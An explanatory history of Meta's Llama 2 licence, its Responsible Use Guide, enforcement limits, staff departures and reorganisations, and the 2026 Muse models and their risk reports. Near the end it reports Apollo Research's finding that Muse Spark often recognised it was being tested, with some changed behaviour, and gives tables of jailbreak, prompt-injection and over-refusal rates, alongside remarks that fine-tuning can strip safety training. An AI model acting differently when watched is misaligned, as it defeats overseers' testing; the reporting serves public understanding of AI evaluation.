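Meta called Llama 2 open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of the term, asked it to stop. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the OSI objected to the 700 million threshold under point 5 of the definition, which bars licences from discriminating against people or groups, and to the Acceptable Use Policy under point 6, which bars discrimination against fields of activity.

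The OSI did not dispute that Meta might want to keep its competitors out. It objected to the use policy on the grounds that nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out to be good. It argued that work on controlled substances or critical infrastructure, for example, could be very beneficial, and that even a rule to obey the law causes trouble where laws conflict or are unjust.

*Meta can call Llama 2 open source as much as it likes* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2023) quotes Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director, who also took the threshold to cover startups that later grew as large as Amazon or Google. Section 2 of the license contradicts this reading because it applies the threshold as of a fixed date. His main objection still holds, since some companies had to ask Meta for permission.

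Clegg replied in 2024, after the OSI had renewed its criticism. He told Goldman that the debate reminded him of people who insist that only vinyl is good music, that only a handful of scientific and low-performing models would meet the definition, and that nobody owns the words "open source". He did not answer the point about restrictions. "Open weights" is the more accurate term for Llama 2, because people could download the weights but could not see the training data or use the model for any purpose they liked. Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, told Robison that Llama 2 was not fully open source but was a far more open release of a leading language model than others in the previous few years.

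### What the Responsible Use Guide recommended

Meta wrote its *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) for developers who build products on Llama 2. The guide's reasoning is that a model's maker cannot foresee every product, so each developer has to deal with the risks of their particular use. For example, a homework helper for children needs different rules from an internal tool for programmers.

In September 2023 Meta introduced an assistant, AI characters that people could chat with, and tools for making images and stickers. Meta's *Building Generative AI Responsibly* describes how the company followed the Responsible Use Guide for these features.

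| Stage | Advice in the guide | What Meta did for its own features |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a use case | Work out who could come to harm, for instance by interviewing likely users | Reviewed risks to privacy, harmful content, social effects and misuse |
| Fine-tune the model | Write a content policy, prepare representative data, train, then test and red-team | Trained with safety and helpfulness reward models, and added thousands of hours of adversarial testing |
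| Filter inputs and outputs | Block or redirect risky prompts and screen the answers | Used classifiers to catch risky prompts and answers and substitute a prewritten reply |
| Inform users and collect reports | Explain the product's limits and make bad answers easy to report | Let users give feedback on offensive or inaccurate content |

The most specific advice is about filters. A blocklist of words is easy to build, but a word that is sexually suggestive in one conversation may be a medical term in another. A classifier that sorts answers by meaning works better but takes more effort to build. Meta advised developers to test filters in every language spoken where they offered the product, because Llama 2 was trained mostly on English text.

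Meta also warned against relying on any one stage. Safeguards built into a model by tuning "may be subverted" even after rigorous testing, so Meta recommended adding filters around the model.

Meta could follow its own advice more easily than most companies because it had built the model and already had specialist red teams and years of experience with content classifiers. A small company might have none of these advantages. New America's *Responsible Use* criticised the guide for placing "a huge amount of trust" in downstream developers, even the best-intentioned of whom might struggle.

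### What was binding, and what Meta could enforce

Meta told developers to weigh the guide's recommendations against local law and their own companies' procedures. The licence did not require developers to follow the guide, so they could skip red teaming and leave out every filter without breaching the licence.

Two recommendations did have binding counterparts in the Acceptable Use Policy. Developers could not present Llama 2's output as written by a human, and they had to disclose known dangers to end users. Because the second duty covered only dangers the developer knew about, a developer who tested carefully could have more to disclose than one who did not test.

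Meta's remedy for a breach was to end the licence, after which the user had to stop using the model and delete it. Meta also set up an email address for reports of violations. But it could not see what people did with Llama 2 on their own machines, whereas a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts. Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023) and NPR (2023) pointed out at the time that the policy would be hard to enforce.

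Enforcement was weak across the industry. Klyman reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their use policies, and considered the problem especially serious for open models. Klyman also thought such policies could deter misuse without enforcement, because most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule. This seems right for a bank or a software firm with lawyers, but less plausible for a foreign army. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) carried a November 2024 Reuters report that Chinese researchers, some from institutions under the People's Liberation Army, had built a tool for potential military use on a Llama model. SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024) noted that Meta's terms prohibited military applications.

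### The withheld 34B model and the case for open weights

A company with a closed model can release it to a few users, watch what goes wrong and withdraw it. Meta could not do this with open weights, so testing before release mattered more. This fits with its decision to hold back the 34B model until it had time for more red teaming, the one point in the release where Meta clearly chose caution over a complete release. Touvron and colleagues called this a delay, but did not mention a particular danger or set a date.

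Meta nevertheless argued that openness made AI safer. It reasoned that if thousands of outside developers and researchers tested a model, they would find and solve problems quickly, and Meta could learn from them. Clegg told the BBC that openness would also take AI out of the "clammy hands" of the few big companies with enough computing power and data to build it. Training the Llama 2 base models took 3.3 million GPU-hours, an expense that the open release spared other organisations.

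Blumenthal and Hawley had accepted much of this argument in their June letter, agreeing that outside researchers could find vulnerabilities and that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition. But they objected that nobody can recall released weights. The company behind a closed model can update it for every user at once. When somebody finds a flaw in an open model, Meta can fix the next version, but anyone who wants the flawed version can still use it. Later research found that further training can weaken a model's safety tuning.

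Openness probably helps people find problems in a model, and it helps fix them when developers want the fix. It does little to stop people who want to misuse the model, so the strength of Meta's case depended on how much harm such people could do with Llama 2.

Clegg answered that they could not do much. He told Axios that the Llama models were "much, much dumber" than artificial general intelligence, and cited the results of Meta's red-team tests on weapons. He told the BBC that warnings of existential threats mostly concerned models that did not yet exist (Fortune, 2023). This was a reasonable defence of Llama 2, which was well behind GPT-4, but it would apply less and less as Meta's models improved. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work, later told Goldman that he did not oppose open models as such but thought it inappropriate "to keep releasing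 ever more powerful versions". Clegg accepted that there was a limit, telling NPR that if superintelligent models arrived, governments rather than the industry should decide whether to open them.

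## What became of the product group, FAIR and the open models, 2023 to 2026

GenAI kept control of Meta's language models for less than two years after it released Llama 2. Most of the people who built the first LLaMA had already left the company by then.

### Where LLaMA's authors went

In the spring of 2023 Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris with Arthur Mensch, a researcher from DeepMind. Like Meta, Mistral published the weights of its first models, so the two companies competed for the same developers. *Will Meta's Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that Marie-Anne Lachaux became a founding member of Mistral after five years at Meta. She is also an author of the Llama 2 paper, so authorship of that paper is poor evidence that someone stayed with GenAI.

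Smith (2025) noted in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* that more than half of the 14 researchers who wrote the LLaMA paper left Meta within months of publishing it. By May 2025, 11 had gone. Johnivan, citing a count by Business Insider, wrote that Naman Goyal had moved to Thinking Machines Lab, Eric Hambro to Anthropic and Aurelien Rodriguez to Cohere. Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar were still at Meta. That count is now eighteen months old, and Meta has since rebuilt its AI organisation, so it does not show where Touvron works today.

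Accounts differ on why people left. The Information's sources blamed competition with the OPT team for computing power. That may explain some of the bitterness of early 2023, but it explains less about later departures, because by then Meta was buying huge numbers of chips. Meta may also have recognised the work too late. By Ross Taylor's account, language models were not a company priority in 2022, and Meta announced GenAI only after LLaMA was finished.

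By then other companies were competing for the same people. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, described researchers increasingly choosing OpenAI or well-funded start-ups, and Google reportedly offering seven-figure stock grants to keep its own staff. The pull of start-ups best fits the known destinations, since Mistral, Cohere, Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab are all young AI companies, but where people went is only weak evidence of why they left.

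### Who controlled the language models

| From | Group in charge of the main language models | Leaders | Position of FAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GenAI | Ahmad Al-Dahle | Separate lab, closer to GenAI from January 2024 |
| May 2025 | AGI Foundations | Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel | Separate lab |
| Summer 2025 | TBD Lab, in Meta Superintelligence Labs | Alexandr Wang, head of the whole organisation | Research hub in the same organisation |

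GenAI grew at first. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta was breaking up its Responsible AI team and moving most of its members into GenAI. People who assessed risks could now work more closely with those building the models, but they also answered to managers whose job was to ship products.

In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced that Meta was bringing FAIR and GenAI together. Kahn called this a merger and compared it with Google's combination of its AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. It seems to have been looser than that, since in May 2025 Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* still described FAIR as a separate unit. The two groups did come under the same senior manager, chief product officer Chris Cox. LeCun reported to him, as Al-Dahle had when GenAI began.

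Zuckerberg also said that Meta had started training Llama 3 and would have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta had trained the largest LLaMA model on 2,048 A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

GenAI then had its best year. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B were both state of the art among open models on release, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. But Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, was "widely panned as a dud", according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026).

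Meta faced two separate accusations about Llama 4's test scores. It later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of the model to raise some scores, Kahn wrote. Critics also accused it of training the model on the test questions. A Meta AI executive who has since left denied this at the time, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that", according to Fortune (2026).

Llama 4 was probably not the only reason for what came next. In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) thought that losing the lead in open models to DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was what really pushed Meta to act.

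In May 2025 Cox split the product organisation in two. Connor Hayes took charge of the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Al-Dahle and Frenkel led the other unit, AGI Foundations, which took over the Llama models and one FAIR team working on multimedia. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most work. Axios reported that Meta cut no jobs in the reorganisation.

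The arrangement lasted one summer. On 30 June Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI teams, including FAIR, into a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs. He chose Wang to run it, having just agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Wang's company, Scale AI, which prepares training data. Goldman (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that his memo also announced a new lab for the next generation of models. Wang then closed the AGI department and gave the large models to a small group named TBD Lab, according to The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang*.

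In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division. In March 2026 it added an engineering group under Maher Saba to build what an internal memo called a "data engine" for improving the models. Saba reports to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, and works alongside Wang's organisation.

### Two complaints about neglect

Joelle Pineau, who led AI research, had already left in 2025. That autumn LeCun, who now reported to Wang, told colleagues he planned to leave and start a company. Smith, citing the Financial Times, wrote that the company would develop "world models", systems that use video and spatial data as well as text to learn how their surroundings behave.

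LeCun had left Meta by January 2026. He told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg had "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization" after Llama 4. He also called Wang inexperienced and predicted that more people would leave. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026) includes no reply from Meta.

The reorganisations support LeCun on the main point, since a new lab took over the large models from the managers who had run Llama within months of Llama 4's release. He is a less neutral witness on whether this was a mistake, because he had long doubted that language models could lead to human-level AI and was starting a company based on a different approach. Llama 3 is evidence that GenAI could build strong models, but weaker evidence that the group would have recovered from Llama 4, because many people had left in between.

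Former employees had made a similar complaint about Meta's treatment of FAIR, telling Fortune earlier in 2025 that the lab was "dying a slow death" while Meta favoured its commercial teams. This is compatible with LeCun's account, because FAIR lost people and hardware to GenAI in 2023, and GenAI's successors lost their models to TBD Lab in 2025. FAIR did keep producing research, and heise online's *Head of AI research leaves Meta* mentions work on recognising speech from brain activity without surgery, and Dino, a computer vision model. The complaint was about priorities, though, and people who have quit are more likely than others to make it.

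Wang's 2025 plan kept FAIR as the main research hub, where researchers would develop ideas that other teams could use to train larger models. In June 2026 Meta had a new vice president of AI research, Dawn Song, who described the next frontier as agents that are "economically valuable" (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Song's emphasis suggests a research programme closer to products than FAIR's original one, though one interview is thin evidence of what the lab does day to day.

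People have also left the new organisation. In September, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta had launched its new models and assistant.

### Later licences and safety tools

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it kept the Llama 2 licence's threshold of 700 million monthly users but relaxed the ban on using Llama's output to train other models. Developers could now do so if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Meta had updated its Responsible Use Guide for Llama 3 that April and still recommended filtering prompts and answers.

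In December 2023 Meta began Purple Llama, which turned some of this advice into software. Meta described it as a set of tools for deploying generative models safely and responsibly. One of them, Llama Guard, is a classifier that checks prompts and answers for harmful content. A small company could therefore add a filter without building its own, which partly answered the objection that the guide asked too much of developers.

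Meta also wrote rules for its own releases. Its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered severe risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026 Meta replaced it with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which added the risk of losing control of an AI system. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) commits the company to testing models before and after it applies safeguards, and to publishing reports on the results. These standards apply to both open and closed models. By October Meta was calling its rules the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

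### From Llama to Muse

Wang's organisation released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights private. People could use it through Meta's assistant, and Meta offered selected partners a private preview through an API. Kahn considered this more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, whose customers could at least buy access. *Life After Llama* called the change a significant loss for the many developers who had built on Llama. Their alternatives included two Chinese open models of about the same date, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, which SemiAnalysis found were ahead of Muse Spark on most benchmarks.

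Meta had said it hoped to open later versions, and in August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a computer with one consumer graphics chip. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reported that it carries the Apache 2.0 licence. This standard open-source licence does not have the limit on large companies or the list of forbidden uses that the Open Source Initiative had objected to in the Llama 2 licence.

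The release coincided with Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which renewed the case for openness. He proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and argued that restricting superintelligence to a few institutions would itself be dangerous. He also proposed giving independent directors a part in governing AI safety, according to Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026). The article objects that personal superintelligence needs enormous infrastructure and so could concentrate power in the platforms that own the data centres, an objection that applies to Meta in particular.

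Meta's releases in October fit both the essay and the objection, because the company publishes some strong models while selling access to its strongest. On 12 October it introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it called its most capable models. It offers Muse Wonder through an API and the coding tool Muse Code, and Muse Wonder Full to Muse Code subscribers (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters that uses 42 billion of them for each token.

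The terms for Muse Spark Open are closer to those of Llama 2 than to Apache 2.0. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers, though apparently not all, use the model for free. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Hugging Face all offer the weights for download, and Meta names no preferred partner.

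### The risk reports for Muse

In 2023 Nick Clegg defended the release of Llama 2 partly by arguing that the model was too weak to be very dangerous. Meta can no longer make that argument about its best models. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological threats before safeguards, because it could not rule out that public use would materially help someone cause such harm. With safeguards, it rated the risk "moderate or lower" and released the model in its assistant.

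The report also compares Muse Spark with other companies' models of the time.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of hazardous biology requests (higher is safer) | 98.0% | 75.4% | 95.4% | 59.2% |
| Successful attacks by an adaptive attacker over several turns (lower is safer) | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Successful prompt injections, AgentDojo test (lower is safer) | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
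| False refusals, OR-Bench test (lower is better) | 8.0% | 8.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Meta noted that most of the agent attacks it tested did not apply to Muse Spark's first deployment, because users could not connect the necessary outside tools. Such attacks matter more for Muse Wonder, which Meta built for agents. The false refusal rate is far below the 96% that Cui and colleagues recorded for Llama 2-Chat on difficult OR-Bench prompts, though Meta may have used a different selection of prompts.

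Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual during it. Meta followed up and found some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities, and went ahead with the release.

Several of Muse Spark's safeguards depend on Meta running the model itself. The company monitors for persistent misuse and for suspicious behaviour over long periods, and it measured the 98% refusal rate on the deployed system rather than on the model alone. Muse Wonder Full relies partly on similar protections. According to Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, its model card does not rule out that the model would pose a "high risk" for chemical and biological threats without safeguards, which include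 classifiers around the model.

Meta's monitoring and classifiers do not cover copies of Muse Spark Open running on other people's computers, so Meta gave the model additional safety training. It also published a model card and said the model met its framework's thresholds for release. At launch it promised a full evaluation report "soon". Meta's announcement gives no figure for how well the added training still works after someone deliberately fine-tunes the model to remove it, which would be the important evidence.
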